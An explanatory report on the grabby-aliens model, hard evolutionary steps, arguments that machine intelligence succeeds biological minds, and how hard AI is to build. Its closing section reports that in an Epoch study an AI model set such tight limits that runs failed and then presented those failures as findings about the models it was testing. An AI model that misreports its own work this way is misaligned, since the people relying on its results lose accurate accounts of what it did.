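Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations begin in only about one galaxy in a million but already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. They estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Their count includes very small galaxies, and the Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average ones, so 100,000 galaxies hold about as many stars as 100 Milky Ways.

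The table shows the situation when a new grabby civilization begins, if *n* is 6 and grabby civilizations expand at half the speed of light. A quarter of civilizations fall below the value in the 25% column, for example. The last column gives the range from 25% to 75% for a second scenario, where *n* is 12 and they expand at three-quarters of the speed of light. The angles are based on the assumption that the paper's figures are in radians.

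| | 1% | 25% | 75% | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date after the Big Bang (Gyr) | 9.0 | 15.3 | 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Time until it meets another (Gyr) | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 0.19 to 0.88 |
| Time until it sees another (Gyr) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.43 |
| Width of the largest alien region in its sky | 0° | 8° | 52° | 0° to 18° |
| Share of the universe still empty | 1% | 32% | 83% | 29% to 81% |

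If civilizations expand at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters of new ones can see another civilization when they appear, often across a large part of the sky. Humanity would be in the minority that can't, and would have appeared in the earliest quarter, because earlier civilizations are less likely to see others. In the second scenario, at least a quarter see nothing, and our date is just above the 25% mark. The scenario at half the speed of light therefore fits our situation less well, although its predicted times until we meet aliens are within the headline range.

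The simulation may overestimate these times. It assumes the universe expands as time to the power 2/3, but a power of about 0.9 best fits the last 14 Gyr and the next 6. Hanson and colleagues chose the lower figure because it gives less extreme results. With the higher figure, civilizations begin closer together, hold fewer galaxies each and meet sooner, much as they do when *n* is raised.

### Is our date typical?

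The model makes our date look ordinary partly because Hanson and colleagues choose *k* to produce that result, so the fit is not a successful prediction. The model's advantage is that a deadline makes an early date possible without further assumptions about small stars.

Olson shows how much this choice affects the results. He ran 81 scenarios, combining nine speeds, three histories of how often civilizations appear and three positions for humanity: at the average date, one standard deviation late or two standard deviations late. The table uses his basic history and gives the average number of expanding civilizations we could see with perfect telescopes.

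| Speed (share of the speed of light) | Average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 450 | 1,700 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

With expanders travelling at half the speed of light, the chance of an empty sky is 79% if humanity appeared at the average date and 4% if it appeared one standard deviation late. A later date for humanity would mean more expanders, because it takes more of them to leave no room for new civilizations so soon after now. So if expanders are as visible as Hanson and colleagues assume, the empty sky is some evidence that humanity isn't late.

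Critics have objected to the assumption that humanity should be typical in time, and Olson later looked for a way to avoid it. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, instead uses the self-indication assumption, which needs no forecast of how many civilizations will appear in the far future. The chance that at least one expander is visible is then 1 − *v*³, or 87.5% if they expand at half the speed of light and 27% at 90%. The result does not depend on the birth rate, the history of planet formation or the details of cosmology. Olson is suspicious of this, because an assumption that makes so much evidence irrelevant must be very strong, and he calls the assumption the weakest link in his argument.

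### A single speed for everybody

Olson argues that every ambitious civilization will reach nearly the same practical speed limit. Engineers are already planning small probes that would travel at a fifth of the speed of light, and no spacecraft can reach the speed of light. Somewhere between those speeds, going faster becomes so difficult that better technology helps little. Travel between galaxies takes far longer than anything else a civilization must do to expand, so the speed of its ships almost entirely determines how fast it expands.

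This is a plausible reason for all civilizations to have a similar top speed, but they might not all travel at it. Some might prefer slower ships that take fewer resources. Olson modelled such a mixture in 2014, with rare civilizations that expand at half the speed of light and others that are 100,000 times more common but expand at 1% of the speed of light. Volume grows as the cube of the speed, so each fast civilization can take 125,000 times as much space as a slow one that starts at the same time. The two kinds end up with roughly similar shares of the universe.

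In this mixture, slow expanders are visible long before they arrive, and they are so common that almost everybody can soon see one. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against common slow expanders, provided that they change their surroundings visibly. Rare slow expanders would be hard to rule out, but they would take so little space that they would hardly affect the deadline.

### How much depends on the number of hard steps

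The predictions change only moderately between 3 and 12 steps. With a higher power, more civilizations are born in a short period near the end, so they are closer together and meet sooner. With one hard step or none, the model could still describe how expanding civilizations fill space, but there might be little earliness to explain.

The power law also only approximates the longer formula for when civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues find that, if humanity ranks near the middle, the two agree to within about a factor of two on average when there are either ten or more steps, or at least three steps and planets that can last more than 50 Gyr. The fit is worse if humanity is among the earliest, because most civilizations then appear after the formation of suitable stars has begun to decline. If planets last only about 10 Gyr, the puzzle of humanity's earliness is weak and the power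 law is usually unreliable.

### Cook's replication

Tristan Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, tested the conclusion by assigning probabilities to the possible values of eight of the main quantities, including the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, the longest time a planet stays habitable, the speed of expansion and the share of civilizations that become grabby. He then updated on three facts: humanity's date, its appearance about 4.5 Gyr into a habitable window of roughly 5.5 Gyr, and the lack of any visible grabby civilizations.

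Hanson and colleagues implicitly treat humanity as a random draw from all the civilizations at our stage that ever exist. Using the same rule, Cook is about 85% confident that no grabby civilization lies in our future light cone, the part of the universe we could ever affect. Under the self-indication assumption, he is almost certain that there are many. Both results hold when he spreads his starting probabilities evenly over wide ranges.

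Cook gets the 85% because his calculation can explain our date without a deadline. If humanity would be absurdly early were long-lived planets able to host civilizations, our date is evidence that they can't, and also evidence against a large number of hard steps. Once both possibilities are unlikely, our date needs no deadline to explain it. When he gave more weight to long habitable times, the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe fell to about 58%. If he were certain that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life, he would expect grabby civilizations in our future.

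He also accuses Hanson and colleagues of comparing humanity with two different groups. They compare the Earth with planets that last about as long to estimate *n* from its remaining time, but they compare humanity with civilizations on all planets to show that it is early. If they used only planets like the Earth for both comparisons, the Earth's remaining time would still suggest several hard steps, but humanity would hardly be early, because star formation is winding down and nearly all the civilizations on such planets will appear within about 50 Gyr. If they used all planets for both, humanity's early date would favour a small *n*.

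Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that without a deadline we must accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets, but says a deadline is a third option. He thinks Cook's starting assumptions nearly rule out a deadline. Cook's three sets of probabilities for the number of hard steps have medians of 0, 1 and 3, and his median for the longest habitable time is about 10 Gyr, although half of all stars last more than 5,000 Gyr. Hanson also notes that Cook uses Olson's formula instead of simulating how civilizations block one another, but doubts this matters much.

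The complaint about starting assumptions is partly fair. When Cook started with a median of 500 Gyr, however, the evidence lowered it to 7 Gyr. Hanson attributes this to the many cases in which grabby civilizations are too rare to set a deadline. Cook answered that a deadline works only if the number of grabby civilizations falls within a narrow range, because too few would leave the late planets untouched and too many would already have reached Earth.

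Cook also argues that a deadline doesn't fully explain why we live on a short-lived planet. If the universe became habitable at 5 Gyr and the deadline comes at 20 Gyr, a planet that was habitable throughout has three times as long as the Earth, so with six hard steps it is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to produce a civilization. Such a planet has already had 8.8 Gyr, compared with 4.5 Gyr for the Earth, which makes it about 56 times as likely to have produced one by now.

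Hanson and colleagues also found a similar problem. If planets can last more than about 20 Gyr and there were more than about four hard steps, fewer than a tenth of the stars that have produced civilizations by today should be as young as the Sun. They suggest that either *n* is smaller or some of the steps took place around an older star before life reached the Earth. A third possibility is that small stars rarely host civilizations, which would explain the Sun's age without a deadline.

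## Why biological minds may be a passing stage

A species that completes every hard step and appears before any deadline may not stay biological for long. The writer Samuel Butler complained in 1863 that "the machines are gaining ground upon us". In 1966 MacGowan and Ordway argued in *Intelligence in the Universe* that any society that develops highly intelligent automata must expect them to take control. Dick extended this worry to the whole universe and concluded that only about one civilization in a million is still biological.

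### Dick's premises

Dick's 2003 paper has three premises. The oldest civilizations are billions of years old, technological civilizations last longer than a century and probably much longer, and culture eventually changes minds more than biology does. A Medley of Potpourri's *Evolution from biological to mechanical* (2019) attributes a longer version to him, which spells out more of the steps:

1. Natural selection produces intelligence on other planets.
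2. That intelligence is older than ours.
3. Intelligence produces culture.
4. Culture evolves.
5. Increasing intelligence is a central goal of cultural evolution.

The longer version leaves out how long civilizations last, although Dick's figure of one in a million depends directly on it.

Dick takes the first premise from the astronomers who search for alien signals, and says he assumes no more than they do about how common intelligence is. If Carter is right, there are few civilizations, but most of them could still be machines.

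For the second premise, Dick assumes that the first Sun-like stars formed about a billion years after the Big Bang and that intelligence took another five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did here. The first civilizations would now be about 7.5 billion years old, and the oldest in our galaxy four or five billion. Because of the selection effect, Earth's history is weak evidence of how often intelligence evolves, but it is a better guide to how long evolution takes where it succeeds. Hard steps mean that more civilizations arise late than early, but most of those that exist now would still be old. Under the power law of Hanson and colleagues, with six hard steps and no civilization blocking another, 64% of the civilizations that exist now would have begun more than a billion years ago.

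The third premise is true of some animals as well as humans. Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?*, which summarizes a later paper by Dick, gives the example of chimpanzees, which pass technology from one generation to the next. Chimpanzees are not close to building computers, so culture alone is not enough to produce machine intelligence. Dick's argument applies only to cultures that already have advanced technology.

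Earth offers good evidence for the fourth premise. The human brain's size and structure have not changed in 100,000 years, while culture has gone from stone tools to spacecraft. But Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of how culture evolves. In some older theories, societies progress through fixed stages from simple to complex. In Darwinian theories, ideas vary and compete, with no particular direction. Neither kind can predict our future, let alone that of another species, so Dick extrapolates from current trends.

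Dick's fifth premise, which he calls the *Intelligence Principle*, is that preserving and increasing knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural change, and that societies will raise their intelligence as far as they can. His reason is that knowing more gives people and societies a competitive advantage, and that greater intelligence helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other human species. A society that turns down a chance to become more intelligent therefore does so "at its own peril". Dick expects artificial intelligence to matter more than genetic engineering, which has to work within the structure of the human brain.

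Dick gives a timetable that starts when a civilization enters the age of electronic computers. The civilization is biological for the first century, a mixture of biology and machinery until about a thousand years, and mechanical after that. Humanity is about 80 years in. Dick had no other civilization to study, so he relied on forecasts about the Earth, mainly by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He therefore uses predictions about our future as evidence about what has already happened elsewhere.

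### The argument from duration

The cosmologist Martin Rees reaches a similar conclusion in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). He observes that people disagree about whether machines will overtake humans within decades or centuries, but either is very short compared with the billions of years ahead. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of brains, and human brains may already be close to those limits. Computers don't have the same limits, so Rees expects machines to do almost all the thinking that ever happens. His argument applies to Earth's future whether or not aliens exist.

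*Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015) extends the argument to other planets. Evolution is very unlikely to keep the same schedule on different planets, and life around a star older than the Sun could be a billion years or more ahead of life on Earth. If machines overtake their makers a few centuries after technology appears and then last for billions of years, we are unlikely to find an alien species in the "brief sliver of time" before machines take over.

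Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for alien signals, measures a society's progress from its invention of radio, because astronomers can't hear from it before then. *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010) quotes his estimate that a society develops artificial intelligence within a few hundred years of that invention, which makes biological aliens "a highly transient prey". He based the estimate on the growth of computing power, and expected ordinary computers to match the processing power of a human brain by 2040. Shostak (2017), in *Introduction*, an editorial for a collection of talks on alien intelligence, shortens the gap to a century or two.

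The arithmetic is the same in each version. Suppose that a new technological civilization appears once every thousand years, stays organic for its first thousand years, and then continues as machines for a billion. At any moment there will be about one organic civilization and a million machine civilizations, so a random look finds an organic one about once in a million tries. The rate at which civilizations appear cancels out, which leaves only the two durations:

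organic share = *o* / (*o* + *m*)

Here *o* is the average time a civilization spends in organic form and *m* is the average time it spends as machines. The averages include civilizations that never reach the machine phase. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The organic phase lasts 1,000 years unless stated otherwise.

| Assumption | Organic share |
|---|---|
| Every civilization changes over, and its machines last 1 billion years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
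| Every civilization changes over, and its machines last 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Every civilization changes over, and its machines last 10,000 years | 1 in 11 |
| Only 1 in 1,000 changes over, and its machines last 1 billion years; the rest die out | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 never changes over and lasts 1 billion years in organic form; the rest change over, and their machines last as long | 1 in 100 |

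The fourth row shows that the conclusion would hold even if most civilizations destroyed themselves before building intelligent machines. One machine civilization that lasts a billion years adds as many years to the total as a million organic ones that last a thousand years each. Organic civilizations would make up half the total only if about 999,999 in a million destroyed themselves first.

The last row is more of a problem for Dick's one-in-a-million figure. If even 1% of civilizations stay organic and last as long as machines, the organic share is 10,000 times larger. Most civilizations would still be machines, but his figure requires that almost no biological civilization lasts very long. His only reason for this is that long-lived civilizations should have become machines by then.

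Astronomers also find whatever is easiest to detect, rather than a random sample. Rees thinks we might recognize only a small and unusual fraction of the intelligence that exists. If an organic civilization were a thousand times easier to detect than a machine one, the first discovery would be organic about once in a thousand cases instead of once in a million.

### Whether machines last that long

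Dick expects intelligent machines to be practically immortal because they can repair and update themselves and pass everything they know to the next generation. They would also tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. Shostak says that machines have "no obvious limits to the length of their existence".

These are reasons to think that one machine could last a long time, but the duration argument requires a whole machine civilization to last. Human civilization has lasted far longer than any person, and a society of immortal machines could still destroy itself in a war or by copying a mistake into every member.

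A machine civilization with a 1% chance of ending in any century would last 10,000 years on average (the third row of the table). To last a billion years on average, it would need a risk of no more than about 1 in 10 million per century. Spreading to many stars would help, because few disasters could reach them all, but it wouldn't protect against a flaw that every copy shared.

The lifetimes of biological civilizations are also uncertain. Dick quotes the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that humanity has a 70% chance of surviving another five centuries and could then last for millions of years. Dick estimates that a civilization that can't prevent cosmic disasters would last anywhere from 100 years to tens of millions of years. No known civilization is much older than a century by his measure, so the billion years is an assumption about what might be possible.

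Dick expects machines to keep changing through culture over all that time, and perhaps to give way to something else. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest that natural selection will no longer apply to machines, and that they might live quietly for a billion years. But selection seems likely to continue if machines make copies that differ from one another, since the kinds that make more copies would become more common. The duration argument holds either way, as long as whatever replaces the first machines isn't organic.

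### Why biology has to come first

All these arguments assume that organic intelligence comes before machine intelligence. *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation* (2024) infers this order from the fact that humans have made every known AI system. That is evidence from only one planet, but there is a more general reason to expect the same order elsewhere.

Natural selection can begin with anything that copies itself and sometimes makes mistakes. Nobody has to plan it, and each new version only has to work slightly better than its rivals. A computer chip can't begin this way because a partly formed chip doesn't copy itself, so natural selection can't improve it. Somebody has to purify the silicon, etch the circuits and write the software, which takes a large industry. The first chips therefore need designers, and the first designers have to come from a process that works without a designer, such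 as natural selection.

Critics of evolution similarly argue that some biological systems have too many interdependent parts to have evolved in small steps. The usual answer is that earlier versions had fewer parts or did a different job, and the organisms carrying them kept reproducing. The genetic code and the machinery that reads it may have become dependent on each other in this way. This answer doesn't work for early chips, because they don't reproduce.

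A *bootstrapping stage* is one that a process needs to start but not to continue. The claim that biology is such a stage has two parts. The first, that machines need biology to get started, is quite secure if "biology" means anything that evolves without a designer, whatever its chemistry. The second is that machines eventually won't need it. For that, they would have to do much more than design better chips and software. They would also have to mine and refine the materials, generate the power, and build and repair the factories. Even very intelligent machines will need people until they can do all of this.

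Moravec compares the shift from biological to machine intelligence to a takeover that may have happened at the origin of life. Some researchers have suggested that the first things to reproduce were simple systems such as clay crystals, and that RNA or DNA developed among them and then replaced them. If so, these systems were a stage that helped life as we know it get started. Nobody has shown that this happened, so the comparison illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it.

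### The boot loader

When a computer starts, its working memory is empty. The operating system, the large program that runs all the others, is stored on a disk, and the processor can't run it until it is in memory. A small program called a *boot loader* runs first, copies the operating system into memory and hands over control to it.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, applied the term "boot loader" to humanity on 3 August 2014. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduces two messages he posted that day. In one he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the other he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said it was increasingly probable that they were. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he repeated the idea in April 2025 without expressing that hope. The idea is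 older than the phrase, since Shostak had already suggested in 2010 that humanity's main role in the universe might be to create its successor.

Musk's boot loader comparison makes the order of events clear. Arena Magazine points out that a boot loader stops running but isn't necessarily deleted, so the phrase doesn't by itself imply that humans will die out. But the comparison is misleading because a boot loader starts a program that somebody has already written, while humans have to invent the machines that might succeed them. It also suggests that humans have a purpose. Arena Magazine concludes that if Musk is right, humans exist to create a superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because natural selection had no such aim. The bacteria that first put oxygen in the air were necessary for humans, but they didn't exist in order to produce us.

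### What succession could mean

Succession could happen in several ways, and the people who predict it often have different ones in mind.

Moravec predicted in 1988 that the human race would be "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and replaced by its artificial descendants, and he thought we should be proud of them. In this version, human minds don't continue, though some of what they have learned does. Biological people might survive for a long time without much influence.

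Kurzweil expects people to have their brains scanned and copied into computers, where they would live as software. Dick would count such a civilization as postbiological, but someone who believed the copies were the same people might say that humanity had survived. This version depends on copying brains, which is a different technical problem from building a new kind of mind.

A third possibility is merging, in which people add machinery to their brains until there is no clear boundary between the two. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", quoted in Dazed, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote that humanity can either be the boot loader for machine intelligence and "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or find out what a successful merge looks like. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman started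 to connect brains with computers. Musk's company Neuralink has a similar product meant to let people control devices by thinking. That is still a long way from merging, since someone who moves a cursor by thought does all the thinking in their own brain.

Machines could also remain tools. Frank Tipler imagined self-reproducing machines as intelligent as humans that would settle the galaxy under the control of a biological species. MacGowan and Ordway thought such control could last only if people kept their machines much less intelligent than themselves and regularly destroyed them or cleared their memories. The Nation (2026) reports that Altman now says OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", and contrasts this with his earlier post.

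Machines could do nearly all the thinking and still be tools, with people making the decisions. Rees's claim that machines will do most of the thinking would then be true, but people would not have lost control. A signal from such a civilization might come from a machine carrying out the instructions of living beings. Evidence that machines do most of the thinking would not show whether the original species had died out, merged with them or remained in charge.

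In *"Designed Intelligence" (DI)*, the physicist Paul Davies (2015) describes some of the same outcomes but expects the hardware to be neural circuits that engineers grow from genetically modified cells. He expects the resulting systems to take over their own design. Humans might then step aside, improve their own brains and live alongside the more intelligent systems, or merge with them. Davies wants to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "designed intelligence", and he expects any alien intelligence to be designed and millions of years old.

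### Would every culture make the change?

In *Don't expect ET to be like us*, Dick (2008) lists several objections to his own argument and accepts that it lacks "deductive rigour". The argument assumes that intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, that machines can be as intelligent as people and that cultures make long-term progress. Machines that intelligent could be possible but hard to build, and even if they are easy to build, a culture has to want to build them.

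In *Outer space and cyber space*, the theologian Ted Peters (2016) reviews the assumptions behind the search for machine intelligence in space and finds them weak. He objects most strongly to the claim that evolution is directed towards greater intelligence, an idea evolutionary biologists don't support. This is a good objection to expecting intelligence on most planets with life. It is a weaker objection to the Intelligence Principle, which is about societies that already have intelligence and can deliberately try to get more.

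That principle has a different weakness. Dick's examples are education, information and technology, which all increase what people know. By his own account, the human brain has stayed the same for 100,000 years, so knowledge has grown throughout the history of human culture while intelligence has stayed roughly constant. This history shows that societies seek knowledge, but it is less clear that they would also seek minds greater than their own, particularly if those minds might take control.

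Competition is the best reason to think that biological civilizations would build more intelligent machines. A country or company that refuses to build them may lose to one that does, even if most people would prefer that nobody built them. But greater intelligence may not always win, and a planet with one government, or with a verifiable agreement not to build such machines, would not be under the same pressure.

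Dick also considers whether societies might forbid the change. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2002 for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature, and Dick grants that Moravec and Kurzweil may have underestimated moral resistance. But he expects the objections to weaken over time.

The arithmetic partly supports him. If a ban has a 1% chance of failing each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about 1 chance in 23,000 of lasting 100,000 years. It would have to be far more reliable than that to last millions of years. However, if no rule can last a million years because something eventually goes wrong, we should also doubt that machine civilizations will last a billion.

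Even a temporary ban could matter. If the average civilization delayed the change for a million years, and its machines then lasted for a billion, about one in a thousand civilizations observed at a random time would be organic. Delay alone could therefore make Dick's figure a thousand times too low, even if machines eventually replaced organic minds in every civilization.

### Would the successors be electronic?

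Rees's limits on the size and power of organic brains apply to brains that evolved. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, grow from a single cell and run on what its owner eats. Neural tissue grown by engineers would not have to meet any of these conditions. If Davies is right, the most capable minds could be made of living cells, and intelligence would change from evolved to designed while remaining biological. Rees allows that interstellar travellers might be organic creatures that had overcome death or learned to hibernate.

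This affects the terms of the argument more than its conclusion. Designed tissue grown in a factory would count as manufactured hardware, so it fits this report's definition of machine intelligence. But if it needed water, warmth and nutrients, it would lack some of the toughness behind Dick's claim that machines could live almost anywhere and last almost indefinitely.

Brains also use little energy. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarizes a talk by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton about two ways to build a computer that learns. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but different machines can run exactly the same program. An analog computer can use very little power by using the quirks of its own hardware, but what it learns depends on that hardware, so nobody can simply copy it to another machine.

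A machine that saved energy in this way would lose the ability to pass on everything it knows, which is Dick's main reason for calling machines immortal. Hinton's comparison therefore weakens the idea that machines would have every advantage at once, but it doesn't show that brains would be better overall. A civilization with plenty of energy might choose computers that it can copy, despite their higher energy use. Digital machines could also store what they learned in one place and use low-power hardware elsewhere.

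MIT Sloan reports Hinton saying that humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". But humans are the only known technological species, and they haven't made the change to machine intelligence. Nobody can yet observe how long the organic phase lasts, whether a society can stop partway through, or what happens to the original species afterwards. If Shostak and Rees are right about the speed of the change, people could find out within a few centuries how long the organic phase lasts. The billion-year lifespan proposed for the machines will remain an assumption for much longer, unless astronomers find a civilization that old.

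## How hard the step from brains to machines is

How long the organic phase lasts depends on whether the change from brains to machines is a hard step, an easy step, a fixed delay or a try-once step. Because the change comes after intelligence, it doesn't affect the exponent *n* for civilizations like ours, but it does for grabby civilizations if only machines can expand that far, as the table assumes.

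| Kind of step | Exponent for grabby civilizations | Effect on a successful planet's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Rises by one | Machines arrive hundreds of millions of years after a civilization like ours |
| Easy, with a wait of centuries | Unchanged | Machines arrive centuries later |
| Fixed delay, such as the time needed to build an industry | Unchanged | Machines arrive later by the length of the delay |
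| Try-once | Unchanged | None, but fewer planets succeed |

If six hard steps led to humans and the step to machines were a seventh, the average gap between steps in a window of 5.4 Gyr would be 0.68 Gyr. That would be hard to reconcile with Hanson and colleagues' assumption that a civilization like ours could become grabby within about 10 million years.

A step that takes centuries has almost no effect on cosmic timing. With the same six hard steps and the same window, a delay of 1,000 years lowers a planet's chance of success by about one part in a million. The delay would have to last 9 million years to lower the chance by 1%.

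A try-once step changes how many civilizations become grabby. If one in a thousand gets through, there are about a thousand quiet civilizations for each grabby one, a ratio called the *transition ratio R*.

The scheme classifies a step as easy or hard by comparing its average wait with the time a planet stays habitable, but a civilization may last far less time than that. If the step from brains to machines takes 100,000 years on average and each civilization lasts 10,000 years, the step counts as easy, yet only about 10% of civilizations complete it. Unless another technological species replaces the one that failed, this is in effect a try-once step with a 10% chance of success.

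### The argument from evolution

Moravec thought the step would be easy because evolution had already produced intelligence without aiming at it. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises: evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build something equally intelligent before long.

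Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, find two different arguments here. The *argument from problem difficulty* goes like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Producing it was therefore not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. Engineers will therefore probably do it before long.

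The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* shares the first two claims but relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. According to this argument, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the trial and error of natural selection, using programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions.

Claim 3 needs support from outside biology, because evolution's record doesn't show how good engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough faith in engineers would not need evidence from evolution, since engineers might solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

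The selection effect is a problem for claim 2. Shulman and Bostrom describe one universe where intelligence develops on most planets with life and another where it develops on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce, though it does show, despite the selection effect, that matter can be intelligent.

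### What the selection effect leaves standing

Shulman and Bostrom look for facts that the existence of observers doesn't guarantee. They give the example of echolocation, the use of echoes to find things in the dark. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. Observers can exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. This reasoning uses the *self-sampling assumption*, under which observers treat themselves as a random draw from all observers of their kind.

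Intelligence in animals distantly related to us is evidence of the same sort. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Observers would exist on Earth even without these animals, so their abilities are good evidence that learning, memory and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

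This evidence has limits, most of which Shulman and Bostrom point out. The octopus's way of thinking might not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general mind. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Neurons may have evolved only once, so evolving them could have been arbitrarily hard. The ancestor may also have passed on less obvious advantages. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lines, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

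The timing of the steps is the other main evidence. If there were seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have as much habitable time left as the Earth does, about 1.1 Gyr. By the same reasoning, if there were a hundred, only about one in 5 billion would. Selection effects can therefore hide a few strokes of luck in our past but not hundreds, so ordinary evolution must have produced most of the changes that led to us.

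Shulman and Bostrom also conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. If the last of six hard steps was completed just now, the other five fall at random over the preceding 4.3 billion years, and the chance that any of them falls within the last 6 million years is 0.7%. The timing is much less informative about the whole history of brains, because the chance of at least one other hard step in the 560 million years since the ancestor we share with octopuses is about 50%.

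Even one hard step in the human line could defeat the argument, because the dates can't show how hard it was. Mills and colleagues found the origin of humans in every list of hard steps they surveyed. If human thought required one extremely unlikely change, crows and octopuses would look just as they do now. Shulman and Bostrom reply, as Mills and colleagues do, that an intelligent species tends to prevent rivals from evolving, but this is no reason to think the last stretch was easy.

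Early dead ends could also hide how hard it is for human-level intelligence to evolve. Perhaps nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly all are of a kind that can't develop into human-level intelligence, and the first kind to appear takes every niche. This would be a try-once step, so we couldn't detect it from the dates of events in Earth's history. Engineers might hit a similar dead end, although they can abandon a design and start again.

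The self-indication assumption gives a much simpler answer, making easy intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepted the assumption could have evidence favoring hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one and still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard version was wrong.

The assumption can also count against the possibility of advanced AI. It favours putting the Great Filter after our stage, since that allows more civilizations like ours. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that a filter ahead of us is a reason to doubt that advanced AI is possible, because such AI should be especially good at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel. Shulman and Bostrom think another effect of the assumption makes this argument moot. If computer simulations of people can be conscious, the assumption strongly favours the theory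 that we are in one, and building many of them would probably require advanced AI.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

To test the argument from evolutionary algorithms, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate every brain that ever took part in evolution. They started with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and assumed each had 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. Adding other animals brought the total to 10²⁵ neurons.

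A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and a detailed one up to 10,000 times more. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units might need as few as one operation per neuron.

Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require a computer to run a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that this would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although the inputs they list give a lower end of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. If it had improved at the rate ordinary computers were then improving, it would have reached about 10³¹ after a century.

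Engineers could search for intelligence with much less computation than it would take to simulate evolution. Natural selection produces many lethal mutations and arms races between immune systems and parasites, and it often doesn't favor intelligence at all. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether better methods would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubted that the reduction would be enough to make the search practical.

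The estimate covers only one planet's worth of brains, so the selection effect could greatly increase the computation needed. If just one planet in a million gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, a reliable rerun would need a million times as much. Luck before the first nervous systems doesn't add to this, because engineers already have electricity and working computers and don't need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells.

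### What AI systems could do in late 2026

Engineers have come a long way towards designing minds by training large networks on human writing, computer code and other data, without rerunning evolution. This is good evidence for claim 3, that engineers can solve the problem, but only weak evidence for claim 2. Engineers began with an enormous record of human thought, which natural selection never had, so machines could be easy to build even on a planet where humans were extremely unlikely to evolve.

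The research group Epoch AI tested how well AI models do its staff's work, grading them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set such tight limits on the models it was testing that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

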